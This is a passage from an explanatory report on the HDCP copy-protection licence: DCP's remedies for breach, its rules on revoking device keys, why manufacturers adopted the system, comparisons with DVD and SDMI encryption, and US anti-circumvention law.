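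These powers are better suited to finding an unlicensed chip sale or a faulty handshake than a badly protected key. The rules on key protection are among the most detailed in the contract, but to check compliance without the manufacturer's consent, DCP or a film company would probably have to take the product apart or go to court.

### What a breach can cost

For most material breaches, DCP must give the manufacturer written notice and 30 days to correct the breach. If the manufacturer fails to do so, DCP can end the agreement after a further 30 days' notice. DCP can end the agreement immediately if the breach cannot be corrected. Under the addendum, it can also do so after a third material breach, even if the manufacturer corrected the earlier ones.

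A manufacturer that chooses to end its licence has 90 days to sell its existing stock. If it loses the licence for a breach, it must stop using HDCP at once, even if it still has finished televisions to sell.

Clause 11.4 allows DCP to seek an injunction, a court order that would stop the manufacturer from selling the offending products. Clause 11.5 sets liquidated damages, amounts fixed in advance so that DCP does not have to prove the size of its loss. The manufacturer owes $1 million for a material breach of the confidentiality rules. For a material breach of the compliance or robustness rules, it owes its profits on the offending products, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million.

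A manufacturer that made $200,000 from a faulty product would therefore owe five times its profit, while one that made $40 million would owe $8 million and keep the rest. The minimum could ruin a small company, but a large one probably has more to fear from an injunction or the loss of its licence. A series of related events counts as a single breach, which further limits the total.

These damages apply only if the breach causes or is likely to cause commercially significant harm to users of HDCP, or threatens the system's security. For any other material breach, the manufacturer owes its profits on the affected products, up to the same $8 million but with no minimum. Clause 11.1 also requires the manufacturer to cover the cost of claims against DCP and Intel that result from its breach, and sets no cap.

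Eligible content participants can also sue under clause 11.6 over any product that can handle their films. An injunction can stop sales and prevent the disclosure of keys, but the clause does not let film companies claim damages. They must consult DCP first, but DCP cannot veto the lawsuit. Other eligible content participants then have 30 days to join or lose their right to sue over the same breach, so the manufacturer should not face a series of separate cases. The losing side pays the winner's reasonable legal costs, up to $1 million.

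Rival manufacturers have no similar right under clause 11.6. If a competitor saves money by ignoring the rules, a company that spends money on secure hardware can only complain to DCP or a film company.

New York law governs the contract, and adopters accept the jurisdiction of courts in New York, California and Oregon. A foreign manufacturer with no office in those states must appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. A US court has enforced a comparable licence. HDMI LA, which licenses HDMI, announced that a federal court found the chip maker Availink in breach on December 31, 2025 and rejected its counterclaims, including antitrust allegations, an outcome HDMI LA valued at $14 million. That dispute concerned unpaid fees and use of the specification after termination, which are easier to prove than a failure to make tampering difficult enough.

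### How DCP can change the rules

Manufacturers agree to follow rules that DCP may later amend, but clause 5.1 bars changes that would stop older products from working with newer ones or materially increase the cost or complexity of implementing the specification. DCP can correct errors and clarify the text at any time.

Clause 5.2 gives manufacturers 18 months to adopt changes to the specification and 12 months for changes to the compliance or robustness rules. Changes to fees and procedures generally take effect after 90 days. Products already out of the factory do not have to meet the new rules. DCP's 2021 correction to the locality check fitted this timetable.

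The compatibility condition protects people who own older equipment, but it also makes old weaknesses harder to fix. DCP could not have used clause 5.1 to replace the 1.x key system with one that existing televisions could not use. It issued 2.x as a separate specification instead, and a 1.x manufacturer is bound by the stricter 2.x rules only when it signs the addendum.

The limit on cost is less clear. It refers to the cost of implementing the specification but does not mention the robustness rules, so the contract does not settle whether the limit covers the cost of meeting them. A manufacturer could argue that it does, since no product can use HDCP lawfully without meeting both the specification and the rules. DCP could reply that the wording leaves it free to demand more expensive protection for the keys.

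### How far DCP resembles a regulator

DCP sets technical rules for an industry, charges for permission to work under them, and has contractual remedies against companies that break them. When the FCC, a public regulator, reviewed HDCP in 2004, its criteria included licence fees, compliance and robustness rules, and procedures for changing them.

The FCC invited comments and objections before it made its decision, then published its reasons. DCP must notify adopters of a change, but clause 5.1 does not require it to publish its reasons, and the adopter licence gives adopters no formal right to comment beforehand. According to the FCC, manufacturers that used DTCP, a related system for protecting video on home networks, could join a forum whose members received advance notice of proposed changes to the compliance rules and could comment on them.

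DCP once acted much like an approval agency. Under Exhibit C, a 1.x repeater could use another company's technology to send decrypted films between parts of a single product, for example over a wireless link, if DCP had approved that technology. Digital Content Protection's *Approved Retransmission Technology Objective Criteria* (2023), a copy of rules from 2007, required protection as strong as the robustness rules and a range roughly that of a family home. DCP promised to decide on objective criteria, but an applicant that failed the technical requirements could submit evidence of support from a substantial number of major film or music companies, and the document did not explain how much weight DCP would give it. Content participants also had a right of review.

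DCP approved eight such technologies between August 2007 and November 2009, including systems from Samsung and Sony. It stopped accepting applications on December 31, 2008, about two months after it released HDCP 2.0, which could itself protect wireless links. HDCP 2.0 may have made further approvals unnecessary, but DCP was also judging technologies that could compete with its own. The 2.x addendum omits the option and allows repeaters to send video only through HDCP-protected interfaces.

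DCP's enforcement powers are weaker than those of many public regulators. It cannot enter a factory to examine a chip's design, and if a manufacturer denies a breach and refuses to pay, DCP has to persuade a court. It has no contractual power over companies that have never signed a licence.

DCP has unusual freedom to end its agreements with adopters. Under clause 9.1.2, once an agreement is ten years old, DCP can terminate it on six months' notice without alleging any breach. The adopter would get a refund for the unused part of its annual fee and 90 days to sell its remaining stock.

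## When can a device's keys be revoked?

A manufacturer that loses its licence must stop using HDCP, but the televisions it has already sold keep working because their keys are still valid. To cut off a device in someone's home, DCP has to revoke the device's identifier by adding it to a signed list called a system renewability message. Sources that receive the list can refuse to send that device protected video. Intel built revocation into the first version of HDCP in 2000.

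### From a cloned key to a dark screen

Suppose someone extracts the keys from a licensed television and sells boxes containing copies of them. Each box passes the handshake, decrypts the film and sends it to a recorder. ATSC's *System Renewability Message Transport* (2007), a broadcasting standard for delivering revocation lists, treats such attacks as inevitable. With enough time and resources, hackers can get the secret key out of one device and use it to make unlimited clones.

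Digital Content Protection (DCP) or an eligible film company can start the revocation process. A manufacturer can request revocation only for keys that DCP issued to it. Under DCP's licence, the manufacturer must support the request with a sworn statement and cover DCP's costs, including the cost of producing and distributing the new revocation list. The secrecy rules require a manufacturer to report leaked keys immediately, but not to request and pay for a revocation.

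DCP notifies the manufacturer that received the keys. If the manufacturer consents or loses the dispute, DCP adds the identifier to a new list, signs the list and sends it to the content participants. These companies have to deliver the list because DCP has no direct connection to the players in people's homes. They put it on new discs, and broadcasters can transmit it with their programmes. According to ATSC, the list on a DVD is a file that the player reads during playback. A recorder that copies a protected broadcast must keep the list with the recording, so that it reaches any player that later plays the copy.

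The basic revocation list has room for only 944 device identifiers. Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP) limits it to 5,116 bytes in its HDCP 2.2 specification. DCP's signature takes up 384 of those bytes, the headings take up 12, and each identifier takes up 5. DCP can append extensions that each hold up to 1,023 more identifiers, but a player only has to be able to store the basic list.

An HDCP 2.x source replaces its stored revocation list only if the new one has a higher version number and a valid signature from DCP. The signature stops outsiders from forging revocations, and the version number stops an old disc from undoing a recent one. In 2007, ATSC described HDCP as a system that did not store its lists, so a player had to rely on the list that came with the content it was playing. A cloned device that DCP revoked in June would still have worked with a disc pressed in May. A player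 that stores lists can reject the clone even when playing the May disc, but only if it has already received the newer list from another disc or a broadcast.

The Cisco developer Verkuil explains in *HDCP for HDMI Receivers* that the source device compares the revocation list with the identifiers of all connected devices, including those behind a repeater.

Microsoft's documentation page *OPM_SET_HDCP_SRM* describes the last step on a Windows computer. A video program passes the new list to the computer's video output. If HDCP is on, the output checks the connected devices against it and stops displaying video if it finds a revoked one. If HDCP is off, the output stores the list and checks it when a program next turns HDCP on.

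Revocation does not disable the whole device. In ATSC's example, a DVD player stops sending the film to its HDCP output, while its other video outputs keep working. The television that the keys came from has the same identifier as the clones, so a source cannot distinguish between them. The television's owner would lose protected video over HDCP even if they had done nothing wrong.

Clause 1.55 states that neither the licence nor the HDCP specification prescribes how a product should respond once an identifier is invalid. The specification requires the source to check the list, and the compliance rules require it to report the result to the system that supplied the film. The response then depends on the upstream licence for that system, which may require the player to shut off its HDCP output.

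### The three grounds

Clause 7.2 allows revocation on only three grounds:

- **Cloning.** The same device key set is in more than one device.
- **Loss of secrecy.** Someone has disclosed the keys in breach of an agreement, made them public, lost them, stolen them, intercepted them or sent them to the wrong place.
- **An official order.** A court, the US National Security Agency or another competent government authority requires DCP to revoke the identifier.

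Revocation is a way to repair a breach of security, but clause 7.3 expressly forbids DCP to revoke keys because a model or product line does not comply, or because the manufacturer has otherwise breached its contract.

If a company sells a million televisions that send decrypted films to an unprotected output, DCP can claim damages, ask a court to stop further sales and eventually end the licence. It cannot revoke the televisions' identifiers, so those already in homes will keep receiving films and sending them out unprotected. The licence gives no reason for this restriction, but one effect is to protect households that bought the televisions in good faith. It also stops DCP from threatening to switch off a manufacturer's existing products to win an argument about the manufacturer's next design.

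A manufacturer's breach can give DCP a ground for revocation if it causes keys to be cloned or leaked. The compliance rules require a separate key set for each television. If a company saved money by putting one key set into 10,000 televisions, it would breach those rules and allow DCP to revoke the keys. DCP could then cut off all 10,000 televisions with a single entry on the revocation list.

Clause 7.3 also bars DCP from revoking products merely because third parties have compromised the general security of HDCP. DCP must still show that one of the three grounds applies to the specific identifier. This appears to prevent DCP from revoking an entire generation of televisions to force their replacement after a failure of the whole system, such as the leak of the 1.x master key. But DCP might claim that the leak had made the secret keys of every 1.x device "public".

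The third ground does not require a security failure. The contract does not explain why it names the National Security Agency, and it does not limit the reasons for which an authority could demand a revocation. A manufacturer could still object, but an arbitrator may decide only whether a ground exists. The arbitrator could consider whether the agency had required DCP to act, but not whether the agency was right to do so.

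### How a manufacturer can object

DCP must normally give the manufacturer 15 business days' notice and state the ground for revocation. To object, the manufacturer must submit a sworn statement of facts that contradict DCP's case within that period. DCP then has 15 days to declare a dispute or to drop the revocation with the consent of any film companies that requested it.

If the manufacturer objects, DCP cannot revoke the keys unless an arbitrator or a court allows it, or the manufacturer changes its mind. DCP or the manufacturer can start the arbitration. A film company that requested the revocation can also start it, but normally only if at least two other eligible film companies join. A television company that bought chips containing the disputed keys can take part, and if it receives notice but stays out, the decision still binds it.

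The American Arbitration Association appoints a single arbitrator, and the case is formally seated in Portland, Oregon. The party seeking revocation has the burden of proof. Exhibit A requires it to show that the ground for revocation more likely than not exists (a "preponderance of the evidence"). Clause 7.3 instead lets DCP proceed once the arbitrator finds a "likelihood of success", the test that courts apply to temporary orders. The contract does not reconcile the two standards.

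If everyone uses all the time available, the process takes about four months.

| Step | Time allowed | Approximate days |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer considers the notice and objects | 15 business days | 21 |
| DCP drops the revocation or declares a dispute | 15 days | 15 |
| A party starts arbitration | 30 days | 30 |
| Other companies decide whether to take part | 20 business days | 28 |
| Arbitrator tries to reach a decision | One month | 30 |
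| **Total** | | **124** |

The parties normally share the cost of the arbitration and pay their own lawyers. The arbitrator must award costs to a winner whose evidence is clear and convincing, up to $1 million from any one party. But the arbitrator cannot order DCP to pay anyone's legal fees, so a manufacturer that defeats DCP may still have a large legal bill.

Clones would keep working during these four months. DCP or an eligible film company can ask a court for an interim order if waiting would cause substantial and imminent harm to manufacturers, film companies or the security of HDCP. The applicant must also show that it is likely to prove one of the three grounds. The court can then order DCP to revoke the keys without the usual notice period and keep them revoked until the arbitration ends.

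### What a manufacturer receives after a mistake

DCP may revoke keys under an interim order, and an arbitrator may later find that it had no ground to do so. Suppose this happens to 10,000 televisions, each worth several hundred dollars. If DCP asked for the court order, Exhibit A provides compensation of up to $25 per television, or the television's market value if that is lower. The total would seem to be at most $250,000.

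However, the same clause applies the licence's general cap on DCP's liability, which is one year's fee of $15,000. Spread over 10,000 televisions, that is $1.50 each. DCP would reach the cap with only 600 televisions and would pay nothing for further mistakes covered by the same claim.

DCP can also restore the keys and pay nothing. It distributes a new list without the 10,000 identifiers, by substantially the same means as it used for the revocation. A television works again once the source connected to it receives the new list, so some owners may have to wait until they play a newer disc. The manufacturer receives no compensation for returned televisions, lost sales or damage to its reputation in the meantime.

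If a film company obtained the court order, the clause does not require anyone to pay compensation or restore the keys, and the film company is not liable. DCP would still have good reason to restore the keys if an arbitrator found no ground for revoking them.

A different rule applies if DCP has a valid ground to revoke one identifier but revokes another by mistake. DCP may then owe the manufacturer for its direct losses, but only if it acted recklessly or with gross negligence, and only up to the amount the manufacturer spent on keys in the previous six months. For a company that bought one batch of 10,000 keys in that period, the limit would be $3,000.

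Manufacturers thus have strong protection before a revocation but very little after one. They can use the procedure to delay DCP for months unless a court intervenes, but they bear almost all the loss under the financial terms if the court decides wrongly.

### Has DCP ever revoked a device?

No known announcement or news report describes DCP revoking an HDCP device, but it may have done so. DCP's own revocation lists would settle the question, since each one includes a count of the identifiers it contains. The lists would not show failed attempts, and because arbitration is confidential, the public might never learn that a manufacturer had successfully resisted a revocation.

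Revocation is better documented for AACS, the encryption on discs, whose administrators revoked cracked keys in 2007. New discs would carry instructions that stopped older versions of PC playback software from working until users installed a free update (Fox News, 2015). The software company Corel warned its customers that they would be unable to play high-definition discs without the update. Stand-alone players were not affected.

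That remedy suited software, because users could download new keys. Verkuil notes that the secret key in an HDMI receiver is typically fused into the chip. Some HDCP products can receive new keys through an update, but the owner of a television with fused keys might have to repair or replace it. This probably makes revocation a more drastic step for DCP than it was for AACS, and may help explain the lack of known cases.

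Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* argues that the value of revoking leaked keys depends on how soon it happens after each leak. CITP had predicted that AACS would gradually fail because it could not respond to attacks fast enough. HDCP's procedure can take four months after DCP has identified the clone and sent a notice, and the new list must then reach players on new discs or in broadcasts.

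### Why forged keys defeat the list

A revocation list works only if attackers have a limited supply of identifiers. In HDCP 1.x, anyone with the master key can use all 138 billion identifiers. A full basic list in the 2.x format covers only about one in 146 million of them.

A manufacturer of unlicensed boxes could give every box a different identifier, and DCP would have to find and list each one separately. DCP could probably list an identifier it had never issued without delay, because no manufacturer would be entitled to notice. But the box maker could instead copy a genuine television's identifier, and revoking it would also cut off the television's owner.

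Under HDCP 2.x, sellers of unlicensed boxes can no longer create valid identifiers themselves, because only DCP can sign a receiver's certificate. Boxes that use the same extracted private key share its identifier, so once DCP revokes that identifier, players with the new revocation list can reject them all. The seller then has to extract a key from another device, which the 2.x robustness rules are supposed to make difficult.

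Revocation still covers only displays and repeaters. Clause 1.55 does not extend to sources, and 2.x sources have no individual identifiers to revoke.

HDCP 1.x also remains a way around revocation in 2.x. Digital Content Protection LLC's 2.2 specification divides content into two types. A repeater may pass Type 0 content to any HDCP device, including a 1.x device with forged keys, but must not pass Type 1 content to any 1.x device or to a version 2.0 repeater. The system that supplies the film signals to the source which type to assign, so 2.x revocation fully protects a film only if that system marks it as Type 1. Marking it as Type 1 also shuts out people with genuine 1.x televisions.

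## Why did nearly every manufacturer sign?

A television works without HDCP, and a company does not normally need a film studio's permission to build one. Yet a television company that stays outside the licence sells a worse product, because its customers' disc players and set-top boxes may refuse to send films to the screen or send them at lower quality. The pressure starts with the studios and reaches the television company in four steps:

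1. Studios require HDCP or a similar system from many of the services and disc formats that carry their films.
2. Those services and formats pass the requirement on to the makers of players, set-top boxes and playback software.
3. When one of these sources finds a screen without HDCP, it blocks or degrades the picture.
4. Buyers prefer screens that show the full picture, so display makers sign DCP's licence.

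The makers of players have to comply because of a contract, whereas the makers of displays respond to competition.

### The studios' contracts

In a 2015 complaint, Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. said that the studio owned or controlled about 6,650 feature films and 50,000 television titles, and that it required HDCP in many of its distribution licences. A service that refused HDCP therefore risked losing a very large catalogue, though some licences may not have included the requirement. The complaint also states that many copyright owners had the same rule, but it does not quote any other studio's contracts.

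European pay-television companies had similar obligations by 2007. Evain reported that the first high-definition services there used HDCP because the studios' contracts required it.

A distribution contract can rely on the technical licences for its detail. Law Insider's *Digital Outputs*, a sample clause that does not name the parties, takes its definitions from the licences for HDCP and for DTCP, the home-network system. It also lists what a device must do when it sends video over DTCP, such as passing on revocation lists. A service that agrees to such a clause must use set-top boxes that comply with it.

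For films on disc, the requirement comes through an upstream licence, a licence for the technology that delivers content to the source. A company cannot make a licensed Blu-ray player without keys from AACS LA, the body that runs the discs' encryption system. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) lists eight founders: Disney, Warner Bros., IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba.

Most of the founders of AACS made electronics, chips or software, so the studios did not simply impose it on the electronics industry. One founder, Sony, also owned a film studio. Intel helped found AACS and had developed HDCP, and the two licensing bodies give the same street address in Beaverton, Oregon.

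### What a Blu-ray player may send to a screen

The AACS agreement bars a player from sending a decrypted film to any digital output, with exceptions for sound and a list of approved outputs. The list contains HDCP, DTCP and a Microsoft system for home networks, and there is a temporary exception for computers with unprotected DVI outputs. HDCP was the obvious choice for the cable between a player and a television.

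The entry for HDCP also requires the player to pass any revocation list that comes with the film to its HDCP circuit. The player must then verify that HDCP is "fully engaged and able to deliver protected content", which means that encryption is working, the circuit has processed the list, and no revoked display or repeater is connected to that output. The AACS agreement therefore bars the player from sending a Blu-ray film through an output connected to a revoked device, a question that DCP's own licence leaves open.

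Other upstream licences also allow HDCP outputs. DTLA, the body that licenses DTCP, lists HDCP in its *Approvals for Persistent Storage and Digital Output Reprotection Technology* as an approved output for films that arrive over DTCP's second generation. A film that leaves one protected system normally has to enter another, so a television with HDCP can receive films by several routes that a television without it cannot use.

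### How AACS closed the analogue route

If the rules had covered only digital outputs, a television company could have ignored HDCP and relied on analogue component cables, which could carry high-definition video without encryption. AACS limited analogue output in two ways, one controlled by the studio and one built into the player.

A studio can turn on the image constraint token, a setting on the disc that requires the player to reduce the picture on its high-definition analogue outputs to at most 520,000 pixels per frame. The agreement gives the example of 960 by 540 pixels, which is a quarter of the pixels in a full high-definition picture of 1,920 by 1,080. The player may enlarge the reduced picture to fill the screen and sharpen it, but it cannot restore the lost detail. The studio must tell buyers about the token before they buy the disc, either on the packaging or in some other way.

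Extron's *"Analog Sunset" Demystified* (2010), a guide from a maker of audio-visual equipment, gives the end of 2010 as the earliest date studios could use the token, and Sony's *What is Analog Sunset?* gives January 1, 2011. But the AACS agreement imposed that delay only in countries that already prohibited such a token on November 30, 2005. In other countries, the clause did not stop studios from using it earlier.

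A second setting, the digital-only token, turns off the analogue outputs completely. Studios may use it on consumer discs only for films released on disc within six weeks of their first showing in that country's cinemas, and they must release a version without the token within six months of that showing.

AACS also phased out analogue video from players, regardless of the studio's settings on the disc. The industry calls this the "analogue sunset".

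| When the player was made | Analogue outputs for Blu-ray films | Unprotected DVI on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 31, 2010 | High definition, unless the disc has a token | At most 520,000 pixels per frame |
| 2011 to 2013 | Standard definition only | Not allowed |
| From 2014 | None | Not allowed |

Manufacturers could keep making existing models under the old rules until the end of 2011. The final deadline covered sales as well as production, so a manufacturer could not sell its remaining players with analogue video after 2013.

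The rules apply only to protected discs. Extron explains that a computer's analogue monitor output could still show everything else at full resolution. The phase-out also excluded cable and satellite boxes, and US regulations mostly prevented operators from disabling the boxes' analogue outputs.

The deadlines probably contributed less to HDCP's spread than their severity suggests. DCP's then president counted over a billion HDMI interfaces with HDCP by October 2008, more than two years before the first deadline. Some manufacturers may have signed because they expected the phase-out, but its main effect was to remove the alternative to HDCP for people with older screens.

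### Computers and graphics chips

A film played on a computer passes through the operating system and the graphics card before it reaches the monitor. The owner can install software that might copy it, or open the case and connect equipment to the card's slot. AACS LA treats playback software as a licensed player, and its robustness rules require manufacturers to make uncompressed video sent through that slot hard to intercept with widely available tools.

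Microsoft, one of the AACS founders, built much of what playback software needed into Windows Vista. Vista's Protected Media Path keeps the film inside a protected environment and monitors software running in the operating system's core. If it detects an unverified component, it stops playing protected content. It turns on HDCP for films sent to a digital output, and it can encrypt video on its way to the graphics card. Ordinary files and unprotected video play without these restrictions.

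A graphics-chip company could leave out HDCP and still sell a card for games or office work. But if a customer bought a Blu-ray drive, the card could not send films to a digital monitor at full resolution, and from 2011 new playback software could not send them to an unprotected digital output at all. This gave the company a reason to sign, even if few of its customers bought the card for films.

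### The "HD ready" label and the move to 4K

Someone buying a television in 2005 could not test it with services and discs that did not exist yet. European manufacturers addressed this with the "HD ready" label. Their trade association, EICTA, made HDCP a condition for using the label, according to Evain. The published conditions are dated January 19, 2005.

The label was voluntary, but it made HDCP, a function shoppers could not see, matter in the shop. A television without HDCP could not carry the logo, even if it had as many pixels as one that did. The manufacturers' own association chose this condition, which suggests that by early 2005 manufacturers already expected high-definition films to come with HDCP.

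The same thing happened with ultra-high definition, or 4K, which has four times as many pixels as full high definition. Protecting 4K video required HDCP 2.2, so owners of 4K screens with an older version, or none, faced the same problem as owners of early high-definition televisions. The complaint by Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. quotes an advertisement for an HDFury converter, which promised to show HDCP 2.2 content from Blu-ray players, cable boxes, Netflix and other sources on displays without an HDCP 2.2 input. The seller had an interest in making the problem sound common, but the advertisement would have made little sense if those sources had worked with any screen.

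A streaming site can also check which version of HDCP a connection supports, using the version names in the W3C registry, before it chooses what to send. So when a new format comes out, studios and services can demand a newer version of HDCP for it and still send lower-resolution video to older televisions.

### Screens and broadcasters outside the system

The first buyers of high-definition televisions had paid for screens without knowing that films would later require HDCP. What they could watch depended on the source. Suppose someone owned a high-definition television with component inputs but no HDCP:

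- With a Blu-ray player from 2008, it could show a film in high definition, unless the disc had one of the two tokens.
- With a new model from 2012, it could show the same film only in standard definition.
- With a player from 2014, it would receive no picture from the disc over an analogue cable.

The same television became less useful each time its owner replaced the player. The digital-rights group EFF called AACS "essentially a tax on legitimate consumers" and argued that the phase-out would not reduce piracy, since people had already broken the encryption on Blu-ray discs. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not weaken the incentive for manufacturers, because a player maker had to follow the rule whether or not it stopped any copying.

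Evain noted in 2007 that a failed HDCP check on a digital cable would probably leave the screen black. A source device could reduce the resolution instead, but few seemed to do so at the time. Some pay-television operators turned HDCP on for everything, while others used it only for particular programmes, perhaps to avoid losing customers with early displays.

Free-to-air broadcasters had less to gain from HDCP and could not agree on how to use it. Some wanted it off by default for unencrypted channels, while others wanted it on with a way to turn it off. If a pay-television company carried a free channel on its set-top box, that company decided whether HDCP was on. Revocation added to the risk, because a box that refused to send video to a revoked television could black out free channels along with paid films.

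DVB, the consortium that develops digital broadcasting standards used across Europe, agreed on signals that a broadcaster could send with a programme. One meant that equipment should not encrypt the programme, and another meant that it should not apply revocation. The revocation signal worked only if HDCP equipment responded to it, and Evain strongly advised manufacturers to make sure theirs did.

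The free broadcasters could influence when a set-top box used HDCP, but had little say over whether televisions included it. A television had to work with pay-television and discs as well as free channels, and pay-television and discs already gave its maker a reason to sign. A television with HDCP can also show unencrypted video, so manufacturers did not have to choose between the studios and the free broadcasters.

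### Did manufacturers have other reasons to sign?

DCP's fees for HDCP come to a few cents per device for a large manufacturer, so refusing to sign would have saved very little. The low price explains why companies did not resist, but they also needed a reason to sign. Encrypting the link between a player and a screen does not improve the picture or sound, so a manufacturer has no reason to pay even three cents for it unless the buyer would lose something without it.

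Ready-made chips also made HDCP easier to adopt. A television company can buy an HDMI chip with HDCP already inside, which saves most of the engineering work. It still has to sign the HDCP licence, because DCP restricts who may buy most of these chips. HDMI does not automatically include HDCP, since the two have separate licences. Chip makers presumably added HDCP because their customers wanted televisions that could show protected films.

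Interoperability is a more serious rival explanation. DCP notes in its complaint that licensees ensure their devices work with other products over HDCP connections. Manufacturers do benefit when any player works with any television, and they benefit more as more companies join. But an unencrypted cable would have been easier to make interoperable. HDCP added a check that could fail, and Evain mentioned early displays whose HDCP did not fully comply with the specification. Manufacturers needed HDCP so that their devices would work with players that required it, so this explanation also depends on the upstream licences.

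The dates are harder to fit with the four steps. By August 2004, 85 manufacturers had already signed an HDCP licence. This was before the "HD ready" conditions and before Blu-ray players went on sale, so these manufacturers cannot have been responding to a Blu-ray rule already in force.

An earlier restriction on DVD players may explain some of these signatures. *Technical Protection Measures* (Marks and Turnbull, 1999) reports that the DVD licence then prohibited all digital video connections because the industries had not agreed on a way to protect them. Manufacturers that wanted a digital link from player to screen therefore had a reason to support a system the studios might accept. They had also just seen the studios make protection a condition for releasing films on a new format.

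Low prices and ready-made chips made it easy to sign, and interoperability helped one system dominate. But the studios' requirements best explain why manufacturers wanted an encrypted link at all. The evidence for this is strongest for disc players, where the contract is public, and weaker for the earliest licensees, whose reasons have to be inferred from the dates.

### Why DVD encryption spread

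DVD encryption also spread through a private licence. The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts films on DVDs, and a manufacturer needs a licence to build a player that can decrypt them. Marks and Turnbull describe how the industries agreed on CSS. Both took part, Marks for Time Warner and Turnbull for the electronics company Matsushita, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

The trade associations of the studios and the electronics manufacturers first tried legislation. In spring 1996 they proposed a law that would have required digital recording devices to detect and obey copy-protection signals. Computer companies rejected it immediately because they did not want the government involved in designing computers, and they thought the signals would be difficult to process and insecure.

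The three industries then set up a technical group, which met almost every week from May to mid-July. The computer companies insisted on encryption. Electronics companies resisted because of the cost and complexity, until Matsushita and Toshiba proposed a system designed for DVD. Their design worked well in dedicated chips but would have used nearly all the processing power of a standard computer, so computer companies helped to revise it. Within days of the final agreement on principles, Matsushita had produced an interim licence with no royalty, only a small fee to cover administration.

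Each side wanted DVD to succeed. The market for video recorders was mature, and electronics companies hoped to sell a new generation of players. Computer companies wanted a place in home entertainment. But the studios would not release their films on DVD without copy protection. A company that refused the licence could still build a disc player, but few major films would play on it.

DVD was also new, so no one owned a player that encryption would make useless, and manufacturers could build CSS into every player from the beginning. The discs still had to work with existing televisions, so the licence allowed ordinary analogue connections with copy-protection signals. High-definition television later gave the industry a chance to protect the connection to the screen as well.

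The licence for CSS, the DVD encryption system, continued to limit what manufacturers could build after the encryption was broken. By December 1999, a poorly protected software player had led to a widely publicised hack, yet DVD went on to become one of the most successful consumer electronics products ever, according to the legal scholar Seltzer (2010). The DVD licensing body later won an injunction that stopped RealNetworks from offering a cheaper alternative to an $8,000 system for storing a household's films.

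### Why protected music failed

The record companies tried something similar with the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a forum for developing standards for protected music. They founded it largely in response to MP3, a format that made music files small enough to send over the internet. The forum issued its first standard for portable players in July 1999. Membership cost $10,000, and about 150 companies had joined by late that year.

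CSS became standard in DVD players, but Gillespie's *Wired Shut* treats SDMI as a failure. The two efforts had looked similar. For SDMI, the major record companies acted together, many electronics and computer companies took part, and consumers wanted portable players.

The main difference was that people already owned music on unencrypted CDs. Marks and Turnbull point out that record companies could not start encrypting CDs without making new ones unplayable on existing players. Anyone with a computer could copy a CD into MP3 files, so a company that ignored SDMI could still sell a player that worked with its customers' entire music collections.

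Players that complied with SDMI's first standard could still accept any file, including an unauthorised MP3. Later, the record companies planned to release music with a watermark, a hidden signal in the sound, that would require consumers to upgrade their players. But consumers could skip the upgrade if they were willing to do without the new protected music, and most had little reason to upgrade as long as the same album was available on CD.

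Manufacturers that built open players did well. The Diamond Rio, a $199 MP3 player, went on sale in 1998, and the record companies failed to stop it in court. Seltzer counts hundreds of portable players over the following decade. She also describes the Squeezebox, which played music from a computer through a stereo. The small start-up that developed it did not need permission from anyone in the music industry.

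Smaller files also made MP3s a more convenient substitute for CDs than copied films were for DVDs. Over the 56-kilobit modems common in 1999, a 60-megabyte album would take less than two and a half hours to download, and a full 4.7-gigabyte DVD nearly eight days.

SDMI probably had other problems, since 150 companies with different interests had to agree on each standard. But weak technology alone does not distinguish SDMI from CSS, which stayed in use after it was publicly hacked in 1999.

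### The conditions for success

The comparison suggests five conditions under which a private licence can spread through an industry.

| Condition | HDCP | CSS | SDMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that buyers want | High-definition and 4K films | Films on DVD | Portable music |
| A few content owners who act alike | Major studios | Major studios | Major record companies |
| No convenient unprotected substitute | Largely met; analogue outputs were an alternative until AACS closed them | Met | Not met: CDs and MP3 files |
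| A low cost of joining | Small fees and ready-made chips | No royalty | $10,000 to join the forum |
| A new format that resets the installed base | High-definition television, then 4K | DVD | Not met: new players had to work with CD collections |

SDMI had popular content, united owners and a low entry price but still failed, so those three conditions are not enough. The two conditions it lacked are closely related, since people had unprotected music because they already owned CDs and CD players. It is therefore impossible to tell from this case which of the two mattered more.

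The evidence that content owners must act alike comes mainly from the broadcasters, who disagreed about HDCP, while manufacturers built televisions to the studios' requirements. If one major studio had offered its films in high definition without protection, manufacturers could have sold unprotected players for them, and the other studios would have had to decide whether to keep their own films off the market.

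The comparison tests the low-cost condition least, because joining was cheap in all three cases. The negotiations over CSS suggest that technical demands may matter more than fees. Electronics companies hesitated over the complexity of encryption, and computer companies would not accept a design that used up a computer's processing power.

All five conditions also depend on a manufacturer needing something from the licensor. Encryption creates that need, since a player without keys cannot show the film. Macrovision, the copy protection on videocassettes, only added a signal that disrupted recording. Seltzer notes that manufacturers could design video recorders to ignore the signal, and Congress eventually passed a law requiring recorders to respond to it. An SDMI player likewise needed no key to play an MP3.

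The "new format" condition may have to be met more than once. Studios could demand HDCP 2.2 for 4K films because few people owned 4K equipment, and owners of older televisions kept their high-definition service under HDCP 1.x. Without a new format, the same demand would have cut off televisions already in people's homes.

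## How much did HDCP depend on the law?

The studios could make HDCP a condition of their contracts because copyright law lets them stop others from distributing their films. Without that right, a streaming service that disliked Warner Bros.' terms could have bought a disc and streamed the film anyway. HDCP has therefore always depended on copyright law, even though no statute required manufacturers in general to include it.

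A legal mandate orders companies to build in a feature, as seat-belt laws do for cars. A supporting law leaves the feature optional but makes a private requirement enforceable, for example by letting a licensor sue over a broken contract or by banning devices that defeat its encryption. HDCP had a lot of supporting law and, for about nine years, a US rule that came close to a mandate for some televisions.

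### The ban on circumvention devices

The most important US law supporting HDCP is section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) also bans making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying tools that defeat access controls, and section 1201(b)(1) does the same for tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying.

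A product falls under these bans if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. In their 2015 complaint, Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. described HDCP as both an access control and a protection for copyright owners' rights.

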